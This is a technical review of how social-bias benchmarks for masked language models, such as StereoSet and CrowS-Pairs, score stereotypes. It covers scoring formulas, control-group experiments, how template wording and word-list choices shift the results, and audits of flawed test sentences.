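On the single-sentence test items, BERT Base had an lms of 82.5, a stereotype score of 57.5 and an icat of 70.2. A model that guesses at random scores 50 on all three, so a stereotype score near 50 can come from a weak model as well as a fair one. On the whole test set, RoBERTa Base had an almost perfect stereotype score of 50.5, but its lms was only 68.2, against 85.4 for BERT Base.

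Nadeem and colleagues also tested a rule that always picks the more negative option, whatever group the sentence is about. On the single-sentence items of their development set, this rule had a stereotype score of 56.4, compared with 58.7 for BERT Base. A program can therefore score above 50 on StereoSet without using any information about groups.

### CrowS-Pairs: two groups in one sentence

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Workers in the United States wrote a sentence about a historically disadvantaged group, then copied it, replacing that group with a contrasting advantaged one. Other workers checked the 2,000 pairs, and 1,508 remained, in nine categories that include race, religion, age and disability.

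The scoring also runs the other way round from StereoSet. So that a common name such as "John" gets no head start over "Shaniqua", Nangia and colleagues never score the words that identify the group. They leave them visible, hide each shared word in turn, as in the pseudo-likelihood, and add up the log probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CPS}(S) = \sum_{w \in U}\log P(w \mid U_{\setminus w}, M)$$

Here $U_{\setminus w}$ stands for the shared words other than $w$. In "Women are weak" and "Men are weak", the shared words are "are" and "weak". Some more invented numbers:

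| Sentence | Probability of "are" | Probability of "weak" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are weak | 0.50 | 0.0060 | 0.00300 |
| Men are weak | 0.70 | 0.0045 | 0.00315 |

The logarithm of the product is −5.81 for the sentence about women and −5.76 for the sentence about men, so the sentence about men scores higher. "Weak" is a third more probable after "Women are", but the verb is more probable in the sentence about men, by a larger ratio. The formula weights every shared word equally, whether or not it relates to the stereotype.

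About one pair in seven starts from a sentence that violates a stereotype about the disadvantaged group. In those pairs, the more stereotypical version is the one about the advantaged group. These are the percentages of pairs in which each model preferred the more stereotypical version:

| Pairs | Number | BERT Base | RoBERTa Large | ALBERT XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,508 | 60.5 | 64.1 | 67.0 |
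| First sentence expresses a stereotype | 1,290 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| First sentence violates a stereotype | 218 | 56.9 | 51.4 | 63.3 |

Nangia and colleagues read the last row as a sign of less bias on these examples, and the row also works as a rough control. RoBERTa scored the sentence about the disadvantaged group higher in 66.3% of the stereotype pairs and in 48.6% of the pairs that violate a stereotype. If the stereotype were the only influence and equally strong in both sets, the second figure would be 33.7%. Something else seems to have raised RoBERTa's scores for sentences about disadvantaged groups, although the two sets contain different sentences and the result for the smaller set could owe much to chance.

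### Scoring a sentence without hiding any of it

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, found two faults in these formulas. First, the models are often bad at predicting the hidden words. On StereoSet, the model's best guess matched one of the two options only 2% to 3% of the time, and on CrowS-Pairs it matched the hidden word 56% to 68% of the time. They argue that a word's probability is an unreliable sign of bias if the model cannot predict the word. Second, CrowS-Pairs hides a different word at each step, so no two predictions use the same context, and the words that stay visible have associations of their own.

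Their remedy, all unmasked likelihood (AUL), feeds in the complete sentence and asks the output layer for the probability of every token at its own position:

$$\mathrm{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\log P(w_i \mid S)$$

A variant called AULA multiplies each term by $\alpha_i$, the token's average attention weight. Attention weights determine how much the network draws on each position, and Kaneko and Bollegala use them to measure a word's importance. Some of the probabilities are below one because the network has compressed the input by the time it reaches the output layer.

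Accuracy rose to between 81% and 99.5%, but the input now included the words being predicted. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of the CrowS-Pairs sentences, the models still recovered 70% to 81% of the tokens. They take the drop as evidence that the score depends on meaning. It does in part, but most of the accuracy seems to come from copying. The low accuracy on StereoSet is also a less serious problem than it looks. Dozens of words fit "The chess player was ___", so a model will rarely predict either of the two chosen words, but it can still rank them. On the second fault, AUL uses the same context for every prediction, but that context still includes all the words with associations of their own.

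The new formulas generally give lower bias scores. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score fell from 58.6 to 52.9 with AUL and 54.1 with AULA, and RoBERTa's fell from 65.5 to 62.4 and 59.5, respectively. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older formulas overestimate bias, but that would follow only if the true value were known. They also report better agreement with human ratings, but the raters judged whether a sentence pair expresses a bias, not whether BERT has one.

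In one of Kaneko and Bollegala's examples, the two formulas rank the same pair of sentences in opposite orders. One sentence says that immigrants "are only good at positions without a lot of human interaction", and the other says the same of Americans. The CrowS-Pairs formula gives −33.84 for immigrants and −31.72 for Americans, so the less stereotypical sentence scores higher under BERT. AULA gives −0.01 and −0.03, which reverses the order. Kaneko and Bollegala say that AULA correctly identifies the bias, and they attribute the other result to the higher frequency of "Americans" in the training text. But the CrowS-Pairs formula never scores that word, so its frequency can affect the result only indirectly, through the predictions for the other words.

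In *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, Zalkikar and Chandra (2024) compared the formulas on the version of BERT that ignores capital letters. On CrowS-Pairs, the original formula gave a score of 60.5, while AUL gave 48.3 and AULA gave 48.2. Whether the model scores as biased towards stereotypes or slightly against them therefore depends on the formula.

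They also tested the measures against a known answer by training four models further on only the stereotypical sentences of CrowS-Pairs, or only their counterparts, and checking whether each measure moved in the right direction. The CrowS-Pairs formula was right in 94% of cases, AUL in 93% and AULA in 88%. A measure of their own, which subtracts the log probability of the original word from that of the model's best guess for the hidden word, was right every time. Since they tested the models on the same sentences they had trained them on, the experiment shows that a measure can detect memorised sentences, which is easier than detecting a general association.

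### Faults in the sentences themselves

A scoring formula cannot correct for a sentence pair that does not express a stereotype. Nangia and colleagues had new workers check 100 examples from each dataset, and a majority of the workers judging each example accepted 80% of those from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of those from StereoSet. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues were much more critical in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks. According to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023), their audit found problems in as many as 94% of the StereoSet samples and accepted only 3% of those in CrowS-Pairs. The pitfalls concern both the idea behind a pair (whether it is a stereotype and whether it is harmful) and its execution (whether the two sentences isolate the stereotype).

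The gap between 80% and 3% probably reflects different standards more than different sentences. The crowd workers only had to recognise a stereotype and agree on which version expressed it more strongly. A stricter reader finds faults even in the examples that Nangia and colleagues chose to print. Their disability pair contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", which changes the subject from disability to race. Their nationality pair contrasts "the Middle East" with the ungrammatical "the Canada", and a model may score the second sentence lower for that reason alone. Nangia and colleagues themselves counted 23 pairs in which both the group and the claim change, such as "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters".

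StereoSet has similar problems. Pikuliak and colleagues reviewed 250 of its gender items and discarded 103 as not really about gender. Many of these used words such as "grandmother" or "schoolboy", but the stereotype was about age. One of the race items is the statement that Norway has a very cold climate, which is not a stereotype about race.

### The same sentences about another group

Pikuliak and colleagues argue that StereoSet would give invalid results even with perfect sentences, because it doesn't test how the model treats the same sentence about a different group. If a model prefers "lazy" to "diligent" in "All women are ___", it may do the same in "All men are ___", in which case the preference is little evidence of bias against women.

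They tested this by rewriting the items for a control group. For gender, they swapped male and female words by hand, which gave 250 usable items, of which 147 remained after the filtering described above. For race (in practice countries and nationalities) and profession, a program replaced each group with ten others drawn at random from the StereoSet lists. They also wrote 142 sets of Slovak sentences on a single stereotype, that men are more competent than women. They scored the English sentences with RoBERTa Base and the Slovak ones with SlovakBERT, a Slovak masked model.

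| Dataset | Stereotypical preference, original group | Stereotypical preference, control group | Correlation of the two scores | "False positives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71% | 64% | 0.95 | 39% |
| Gender, filtered | 68% | 60% | 0.96 | 35% |
| Race | 61% | 58% | 0.92 | 43% |
| Profession | 64% | 58% | 0.88 | 30% |
| Slovak gender | 81% | 78% | 0.97 | 47% |

The log ratio of the two words in the original sentence had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 with their log ratio in the rewritten one. The words and the rest of the sentence therefore determine most of the score, and the group changes it only a little. Six other English models gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. The control groups also scored above 50% in every row, although the workers had not written the stereotypes about them.

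A false positive in this experiment is an item on which the model prefers the stereotypical word for the original group but prefers it even more strongly for the control group. StereoSet counts such an item as evidence of bias against the original group, although the comparison with the control group indicates the opposite. False-positive rates range from 30% to 47%. If the group made no difference and the two scores differed only by chance, the rate would be close to 50%, so the Slovak result is hardly distinguishable from no effect of gender. The reverse error is also common. Among the items on which the model preferred the anti-stereotypical word, it preferred that word even more strongly for the control group in 50% to 64% of cases.

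The models may still be biased, because the original group scored higher than the control group on average in all five datasets. For the English gender items, the mean log ratio was 0.84 for the original group and 0.66 for the control group. This means the stereotypical word was typically 2.3 times as probable as the alternative in the original group and 1.9 times as probable in the control group. Nearly four fifths of the StereoSet score appeared whichever gender the sentence named, and only the rest may reflect a stereotype.

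Word frequency explains some of the shared part. Pikuliak and colleagues compared each item's score with the relative frequency of its two words in Google Books. The correlation was 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Frequency therefore accounts for between 8% and 17% of the variation in scores, so it is one cause among several. They could not tell whether the difference arose because people use more common words when they stereotype or because of how StereoSet collected its words.

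### Negating the CrowS-Pairs sentences

CrowS-Pairs compares sentences about two groups but lacks control sentences without the stereotype. Pikuliak and colleagues negated both sentences in 66 of its gender pairs, for example turning "Women don't know how to drive" into "Women know how to drive". A model that relies on the stereotype should score the sentence about women higher than the one about men in the original pair, but not in the negated pair.

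RoBERTa preferred the stereotyped group's version in 61% of the original pairs and 63% of the negated ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87. With so few pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, but there is no sign of the expected drop. The score therefore can't be read as agreement with what the sentence says, though the model may still have a stereotype, since models of this size handle negation badly. A model that links "women" with "weak" and ignores "not" would prefer both "Women are weak" and "Women aren't weak".

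The other rewritings gave more favourable results. In 65 pairs, changing the keyword reversed the stereotype ("drive" became "cook"), and the share fell from 58% to 48%, a drop still within the margin of error. When the CrowS-Pairs formula was applied to the StereoSet gender sentences, the share fell from 61% with the stereotypical word to 44% with the anti-stereotypical one, and the two intervals do not overlap. Scoring only the keyword in these sentences, instead of all the shared words, reduced the correlation between original and control scores from 0.52 to 0.14. Much of what the two sets of scores had in common therefore came from words like "are" in the invented example.

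### A score from four sentences

The control experiment suggests a better measure, which subtracts the control group's score from the original group's. Pikuliak and colleagues call it $f$. With $w_s$ for the stereotypical word, $w_a$ for the anti-stereotypical one, $t_o$ for the sentence about the original group and $t_c$ for the sentence about the control group,

$$f = \log\frac{P(w_s \mid t_o)}{P(w_a \mid t_o)} - \log\frac{P(w_s \mid t_c)}{P(w_a \mid t_c)}$$

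In the invented example, "weak" is twice as probable as "strong" for women. If "strong" has a probability of 0.003 for men too, "weak" is 1.5 times as probable as "strong" for men. The score is the natural logarithm of 2/1.5, or 0.29. If "weak" were ten times as common in the training text and its probability rose tenfold in both sentences, both ratios would rise tenfold and $f$ would not change.

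Pikuliak and colleagues note that earlier measures, the WEAT and the tests of Kurita and colleagues, also vary both the group and the trait. If a model's predictions obeyed Bayes' rule, $f$ would equal the LPBS of "weak" minus the LPBS of "strong" for the same two groups.

| Dataset | Mean score, original group | Mean score, control group | Mean $f$, with 95% interval | Items with positive $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
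| Gender | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 ± 0.065 | 60% |
| Gender, filtered | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.22 ± 0.078 | 64% |
| Race | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.095 ± 0.013 | 54% |
| Profession | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 ± 0.017 | 62% |
| Slovak gender | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.035 ± 0.04 | 54% |

All four English results are clearly above zero. The intervals for race and profession are too narrow because they treat the ten rewritten versions of each sentence as independent observations. Counting each set of ten as one observation would make the intervals about 3.2 times as wide, but they would still exclude zero. The Slovak result is inconclusive.

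The new score also shows bias overall, but often in different sentences. Its direction of preference matched that of the StereoSet score on only 51% to 62% of items, when two unrelated scores would match on about half. This matters to anyone who uses individual items, for instance to identify which stereotypes a model has learned or to check whether an attempt to reduce its bias has worked.

Several weaknesses remain. Pikuliak and colleagues noticed that results for Slovak sentences of the form "Women know how to ___" often flipped when they changed the tense from present to past. The score still uses only two words from the whole vocabulary, and other stereotypical words might behave differently. Four natural sentences are harder to write than two, and sometimes no clean control group exists. For example, a randomly chosen country may face the same stereotype as the original, which would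 make $f$ too small. Pikuliak and colleagues advise against existing word-filling measures and prefer tests on the tasks a model is used for.

### Does 50% mean unbiased?

StereoSet's ideal score is 50%, on the reasoning that a model without stereotypes should assign the two words equal probability, or at least favour each in half the items. This requires the two words to be equally common and equally plausible in the sentence, and nobody matched them for either. Nadeem and colleagues concede that their assumption could be problematic and give a counterexample from their own data. In "The chef made ___ food", the stereotypical word is "delicious" and the other is "disgusting". Most chefs do make good food, so a good model should favour the stereotypical word.

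The control results show that the concern about odd items corresponds to a measurable error. RoBERTa scored 71% on the original gender items and 64% after the groups had been swapped. Its original score is therefore 21 points above the supposedly neutral value of 50%, but only 7 points above the control.

A neutral score of 50% is better justified for CrowS-Pairs, because it scores the same words in both versions of a sentence. But some pairs should not get equal scores. In one pair, "DeShawn" or "Hunter" is on a horse that rears as he looks at members of the Ku Klux Klan. Nangia and colleagues point out that a man with a typically African American name has more reason for alarm, so a model's preference for the "DeShawn" version may reflect historical fact.

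The ideal score also depends on the alternative to the stereotype. Pikuliak and colleagues distinguish a neutral sentence ("All women are people"), a favourable one ("All women are strong") and an insult to the other group ("All men are weak"). If the choice is between an insult and a neutral statement, the ideal share of insults is zero, not one half. A model that selects an insult to women in half the items and an insult to men in the other half scores a perfect 50%. Subtracting a control group's score does not fix this, since $f$ is also zero for a model that selects insults to every group equally often.

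### Use and revision in 2025 and 2026

The GitHub page for *CrowS-Pairs* now warns, citing Blodgett's audit, that the data "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models. Researchers still use both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet a foundational work with a robust evaluation framework, which is hard to reconcile with the control experiments. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists the minimal difference between paired sentences as a major strength of CrowS-Pairs and their short, isolated form as a limitation. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both benchmarks but cautions that they capture only some of the many forms bias can take. The control experiments also show that a high score need not come from bias.

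Others have revised the sentences. In *French CrowS-Pairs*, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) extended the dataset to French and tried to correct faulty English pairs. *StereoDetect* (2025) reworked the public part of StereoSet into a dataset for detecting stereotypes in text, because the original had "many pitfalls" for that purpose. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) examines how far differences in the make-up of their data explain why StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs disagree. Better sentences can remove many of the faults that the audit found, but filtering the gender items did not lower the correlation between original and control scores. It was 0.95 before Pikuliak and colleagues removed two fifths of the items by hand, and 0.96 afterwards.

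## How the wording of a template changes the result

Published template scores come from a few sentence frames, which researchers often copy from earlier papers. The scores usually count as results about the model, but this is safe only if similar frames would give similar results. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by rewording published templates and measuring again. They wrote the new versions by hand, and a small group of language-processing experts voted on which to keep. They did not search for wordings that would change a particular model's score, so their results do not describe a worst case.

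### One template and four rewordings

For masked prediction, Seshadri and colleagues used RoBERTa Base and the template "[GROUP WORD] is [TRAIT WORD]". They computed the LPBS for lists of positive and negative traits and counted the traits that scored above zero, meaning the model associates them more strongly with men than with women.

| Template | Positive traits tied to men | Negative traits tied to men |
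|---|---|---|
| "is" (original) | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "was" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "can be described as" | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| Mean of the four rewordings | 52.50% | 55.27% |

The other two rewordings, "tends to be" and "is prone to being", must average about 69% and 74% to produce these means. A researcher who used only the original template would conclude that RoBERTa associates nearly four fifths of the traits with women, while one who used only "was" would conclude that it associates more than two thirds of them with men.

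The paper's headline figure for masked prediction, a 162% increase, is the relative change in the share of negative traits tied to men, which rose 34 percentage points from a base of 21%. The same shift lowered the share tied to women from about 79% to 45%, a relative change of only 43%. The headline figure also compares one template with the average of four, which hides the fact that "can be described as" moved the result in the opposite direction from "was". The range from 2.74% to 70.96% shows the instability better.

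Kurita and colleagues used the same original template to get their figures of about 80% for BERT. Changing the model while keeping the wording can therefore reverse the conclusion too.

In each of the three templates with published figures, the shares for positive and negative traits lie within 4.5 points of each other, but the shares vary by more than 60 points between templates. Rewording seems to have shifted most traits in the same direction, largely regardless of their meaning. A test that compares two lists within one template, such as career words and family words, should be less affected, because a shift common to both lists cancels out when they are compared.

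Counting positive and negative scores can also make a small shift look large. If most scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.1 to each makes nearly all of them positive, but changes the corrected ratio of "he" to "she" by only about a tenth. Seshadri and colleagues published the percentages without the sizes of the scores, so readers can't tell how much the model's probabilities changed.

They also fine-tuned RoBERTa Base for three tasks and found similar instability. In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the result on whether the model rated sentences about men or women as more positive. In nine of the 13, a significant lead for men disappeared. In natural language inference, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, such as "A woman ate an apple" from "A nurse ate an apple". The correct answer in this test is always "neutral". The model gave that answer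 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male words, but 17.5 points more often for female words when both sentences were in the passive. In toxicity detection, they added up the differences in error rates between identity groups. On average, rewording lowered the total for false alarms from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised the total for missed toxic comments from 1.22 to 2.77.

### Testing the "semantically bleached" templates

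One way to reduce any effect of the words around the slot on the score is to use words that mean as little as possible. May and colleagues used semantically bleached templates, such as "This is [WORD]", to capture what a model associates with the word itself and not with the sentences it often appears in. An unbleached template has context that contains important information about the bias, such as "[NAME] is an engineer with superior technical skills", which comes from a test of how people judge successful women.

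One cannot measure directly how much meaning a template carries, so Delobelle and colleagues turned the idea into a condition on probabilities. Two templates $T_1$ and $T_2$ are bleached if the model gives every word $w$ in a chosen set the same probability in the slot of either template:

$$P(w \mid T_1) = P(w \mid T_2)$$

They measured departures from this condition by relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

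$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_i \,\|\, T_1) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid T_i)\,\ln\frac{P(w \mid T_i)}{P(w \mid T_1)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Delobelle and colleagues used "This is the [WORD]" as $T_1$ and compared ten other templates with it in BERT Base, first over the whole vocabulary and then over a list of gendered words.

| Template | Type | Divergence, all words | Divergence, gendered words |
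|---|---|---|---|
| "That is the [WORD]" | Bleached | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "There is the [WORD]" | Bleached | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| "Here is the [WORD]" | Bleached | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| "The [WORD] is here" | Bleached | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| "The [WORD] is there" | Bleached | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| "The [WORD] is a person" | Bleached | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| "It is the [WORD]" | Bleached | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| "The [WORD] is a [MASK]" | Bleached | 2.57 | 0.83 |
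| "The [WORD] is an engineer" | Unbleached | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| "The [WORD] is a nurse with superior technical skills" | Unbleached | 5.02 | 0.72 |

A divergence of 0.56 over all words means a word's probabilities in the two templates typically differ by a factor of 1.8. For the sentence about the nurse, the factor is about 150. None of the templates meets the condition, but the bleached ones come much closer over the whole vocabulary. Over gendered words, which matter more for a gender test, the divergences of bleached and other templates overlap. For example, "The [WORD] is a [MASK]" counts as bleached but diverges more from the reference on these words than the sentence about the nurse does.

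The condition only tests whether templates agree with one another. If every template made "man" three times as probable as "woman", they would all pass, although none would be neutral.

Delobelle and colleagues then tested whether different templates give consistent measurements of bias. From lists of stereotypically male and female professions, they drew 20 random subsets with ten of each. They computed the SEAT score, which compares vectors by cosine similarity, for each subset with each template. If two templates measure the same thing, a subset that scores high with one should also score high with the other.

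With the vector for the whole sentence, only 20 of the 55 pairs of templates had a significant correlation, and 14 of the correlations were negative. "There is the [WORD]" and "The [WORD] is there" contain the same words, but their correlation was −0.07. For "The [WORD] is a person" and "It is the [WORD]", it was −0.48, so the subsets that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other. Similar probabilities in the slot did not guarantee similar scores. On gendered words, "There is the [WORD]" and "It is the [WORD]" were equally close to the reference and among the closest templates to it, but their scores had no significant correlation.

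### Why the word's own vector is steadier

The wording of a template affects the result partly because of the choice of vector. May and colleagues used the vector of BERT's opening marker, which takes in information from the whole sentence, so a different template changes it even if the inserted word stays the same. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) proposed using the vector at the position of the inserted word instead, to keep the rest of the sentence from obscuring the bias.

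When Delobelle and colleagues repeated their experiment with the word's own vector, 34 of the 55 pairs of templates correlated significantly, and none of the five negative correlations was significant. The subsets of professions were the same, so the poor agreement in the first experiment was not due to subsets that were too similar to rank. In another comparison, bias scores from the opening marker's vector were only weakly related between words in templates and the same words alone, so the supposedly empty templates had changed that vector considerably.

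The word's own vector still depends on its context. The results of Tan and Celis show how large this effect can be. They measured whether BERT ties men more closely than women to competence and to likability, with both bleached and unbleached templates. A positive effect size means a closer tie to men:

| Model and test | Sentence vector, bleached | Sentence vector, unbleached | Word vector, bleached | Word vector, unbleached |
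|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, competence | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| BERT Base, likability | −0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| BERT Large, competence | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.37 |
| BERT Large, likability | −0.29 | −0.97 | 0.13 | −0.78 |

Switching templates changed the effect size by an average of 0.78 with the sentence vector and 0.50 with the word vector. The average change was smaller with the word vector, but the effect size for BERT Large changed sign in both tests.

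Agreement between templates also does not show that a score is right. If a vector did not depend on its context at all, every template would give the same score, but that score would not reflect stereotypes that apply only in certain situations. The remedy also does not work for probability scores such as the LPBS, because they depend on the model's prediction at a masked position, which is based only on the context.

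### Tense, grammar and room in the slot

Nobody knows why "was" and "is" give such different results, because nobody has varied the possible causes one at a time. The tense could matter because different kinds of text use different tenses and mention men and women in different proportions. Tan and Celis counted 3.4 male pronouns for every female one in Wikipedia, but only 1.4 in a large collection of books. A model might fill a template with pronouns in the proportions found in the kind of text the template resembles. This cannot fully explain RoBERTa's results, though. If "was" only made "he" more likely, it should also raise the prior of "he", which comes from "[MASK] was [MASK]", and dividing by the prior would cancel the increase. The tense must either change the effect of the trait words or make the prior a poor measure of the general lead of "he" over "she". Changing the tense also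 often reversed the Slovak results of Pikuliak and colleagues.

Grammatical fit may also explain why the wording matters. Some trait words sound natural in one template and odd in another. For example, "generous", unlike "careless", sounds odd after "prone to being". In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) measured how natural a sentence is by its pseudo-perplexity, which is derived from the pseudo-likelihood and is low when the model gives the sentence's words high probability. In BERT Large, "She is a considerate person" had a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8, and "She is a concerned person" had 13.8, although both come from the same template.

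For traits related to conscientiousness, they sorted 9,066 sentences into bands of pseudo-perplexity and tested RoBERTa Large on each band. The gender gap was significant in all four bands below 20 but rarely in higher ones. They conclude that the gap shows up mainly in the most common ways of expressing a trait. However, the higher bands contain fewer sentences, which makes a gap of the same size harder to detect. Still, if awkward, high-perplexity sentences hide a gap, a template that reads naturally with only half the words in a list will understate it.

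Shrestha and colleagues also found a large effect from a single added noun. Two of their templates were plain statements such as "my mother is cautious". The other four contained the word "personality", as in "she is known for her cautious personality", to make clear that a word like "clean" refers to character and not to hygiene. These are the gaps for BERT Large, where a positive number means that the model ties the traits more closely to male words:

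| Traits | Without "personality" | With "personality" |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 |
| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 |

A gap of 2.49 corresponds to a corrected ratio of about 12 to 1 in favour of male words, and 0.07 to almost no difference. The templates with "personality" detected no bias in any of the nine groups of traits that Shrestha and colleagues tested. The added noun may have made the meaning of the trait words clearer, but three of the four longer templates also contain a second pronoun for the same person, such as "her" in the example above. The researchers had to mask this pronoun so that it would not reveal the gender, which left the model with less context for its prediction.

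Finally, templates differ in how much probability the model gives to the words being tested. A pronoun for a person fits easily in "[MASK] is friendly", but "it" or "this" may fit better in "[MASK] can be described as friendly", which would leave little probability for "he" and "she". The ratio between two small probabilities is unstable. If "he" has a probability of 0.0005 and "she" 0.0001, an increase of 0.0001 for "she" halves the ratio, but the same increase would hardly matter at 0.50 and 0.10. Training also does little to make such small probabilities accurate.

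The prior is even more vulnerable to this problem than the score of a single trait word. Each template has only one prior for each group word, so an error in that prior shifts the scores of all traits by the same amount. This may explain why Seshadri and colleagues found that the scores of positive and negative traits moved together, but a general change in the probabilities when the trait word is visible would have the same effect. Reporting the raw ratio and the prior for each template would show which of them changed.

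### How much change is legitimate?

Defenders of templates can reply that rewording a sentence may change its meaning, so a different score may be correct. "She was friendly" suggests that the person has died or changed, "is prone to being" hints at a weakness, and "can be described as" concerns a person's reputation. Seshadri and colleagues call their rewordings meaning-preserving, but they also concede that a modified template need not be a paraphrase, as long as it conveys something similar. If a model associates traits with men in past-tense sentences and with women in present-tense ones, both scores may describe it correctly.

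For some stereotypes, the score should depend on context. The test with the skilled engineer comes from research on a double bind, in which people see women who clearly succeed in a typically male job as less likable than equally successful men. A model that has learned this stereotype should give different results for "[NAME] is an engineer with superior technical skills" and "[NAME] is here", so perfect agreement between these templates would be evidence against the measure.

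The reply is less convincing for the masked-prediction results. If the change in meaning were responsible, "is prone to being" should affect faults and virtues differently, and "was" should have no obvious connection with gender. Yet in every template with published figures, the two kinds of trait moved together. The inference test is a clearer case. Switching from the active ("A nurse ate an apple") to the passive ("An apple was eaten by a nurse") changed a deficit for female words into a surplus, and a difference in meaning cannot explain this because both sentences describe the same event.

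If "is" and "was" measure different associations, the result for "is" supports a claim about sentences with "is", but not the general claim that RoBERTa associates traits with women.

### Choosing templates on purpose

One answer is to choose templates systematically and to say what kind of sentence they represent. Shrestha and colleagues set out to cover common ways of describing a person's character:

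1. They collected sentences from Wikipedia and a corpus of books, and had GPT-4 suggest more.
2. They kept sentences of up to 15 words in which "she" or "he" comes before a character trait.
3. They labelled the parts of speech automatically to find recurring sentence patterns.
4. They reviewed the resulting patterns by hand, and repeated the process with the word "personality" as a requirement.

The procedure produced six templates. To avoid arbitrary choices of small words, it compared phrases such as "my father" and "your father" and used the one with the lower pseudo-perplexity under the model being tested. If this selected "my father" but "your mother", the procedure also included "your father" and "my mother", so that both genders appeared in the same sentences.

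This gives the templates a clearer basis than tradition, but choosing them still requires judgement. Shrestha and colleagues changed common past-tense sentences to the present, reasoning that traits can change over time, so their set cannot be used to test whether the result depends on tense, which made a large difference for RoBERTa. GPT-4's suggestions may also reflect phrasing typical of the model rather than common usage.

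Work on generative models has gone further in producing templates automatically. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to write templates from keywords, because other models often produced repetitive ones. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) uses a simpler method, making five variants of a template by substituting synonyms and changing the structure. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) presents LangBiTe, a tool with more than 300 prompts and templates in each of English, Spanish and Catalan. The tool selects those that match the user's concern, such as racism or ageism. A large collection makes one odd sentence less likely to decide the result, but hundreds of templates by the same author or model may still share the same construction.

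The number of templates needed depends on how much results vary between them. Across the four rewordings that Seshadri and colleagues tested, the share of positive traits tied to men had a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points. If further rewordings varied as much and were independent, the average of six would have a standard error of about 14 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 48 templates, close to the 51 per occupation that Hossain and colleagues used. Shrestha and colleagues report that most studies of masked models use two to five templates.

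Rewording can also serve as a check on a published benchmark, since developers might have tuned a model to do well on its exact sentences. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) cites Seshadri and colleagues as the reason for running this check on two current generative models, which rated places on topics such as their inhabitants' intelligence. Neither model showed less bias with the original wording than with the new ones, so there was no sign of tuning. But when GPT-6 Luna was given only a place's coordinates, reversing the rating scale raised its rate of refusal to rate intelligence from 10% to 61%. Refusals don't arise with masked models, because they return a probability for every word in any template, however badly the word fits.

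## How the choice of words changes the result

Even with a fixed template, a researcher still has to decide which words stand for each group. Suppose that a model assigns these invented probabilities to the gap in "[MASK] is a doctor":

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "he" 0.30 | "she" 0.20 |
| Name | "John" 0.02 | "Mary" 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.32 | 0.35 |

With the pronouns alone, the gap is 0.10 in favour of men. Adding one name for each gender changes it to 0.03 in favour of women, with the same model and sentence.

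The rule for combining the words also matters. Adding the probabilities makes the two groups nearly equal. Averaging the logarithms gives a rare word as much weight as a common one, and makes the female words 2.2 times as probable as the male ones. Dividing each word's probability by its prior, as the LPBS does, helps if "Mary" is just a frequent word at the start of a sentence, but not if the model associates doctors with something else about the name, such as the age or religion of people who have it.

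### Where word lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the words came from. The counts add up to more than 18 because some papers used several sources:

| Source of the words | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The text under study | 7 | Automatic extraction picks up words with unintended meanings |
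| Earlier papers on bias | 7 | The words may be rarer or mean something else in the new text |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may skip their own checks of the words |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The choice reflects the researchers' own biases |
| Dictionaries and other lexicons | 3 | Earlier checks may not hold for a new subject |
| Crowd workers | 2 | The workers' stereotypes enter the list |
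| Population data, such as a census | 2 | Most of the data describe the United States |

Many papers gave no reason for their choice of words. In one case, Antoniak and Mimno could not find the complete word list, and in others, a project's published sources contradicted one another.

Some lists partly assume the result they are meant to test. A list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so any measure that uses it will connect domestic work with women, whatever the model has learned about housework. A list for ugliness, which crowd workers had checked, contained "fat" and "wrinkled". A measure that uses this list will connect older people with ugliness because texts describe them as wrinkled. The standard list of unpleasant words contains "cancer", which may be more common in texts about some groups than about others for medical reasons.

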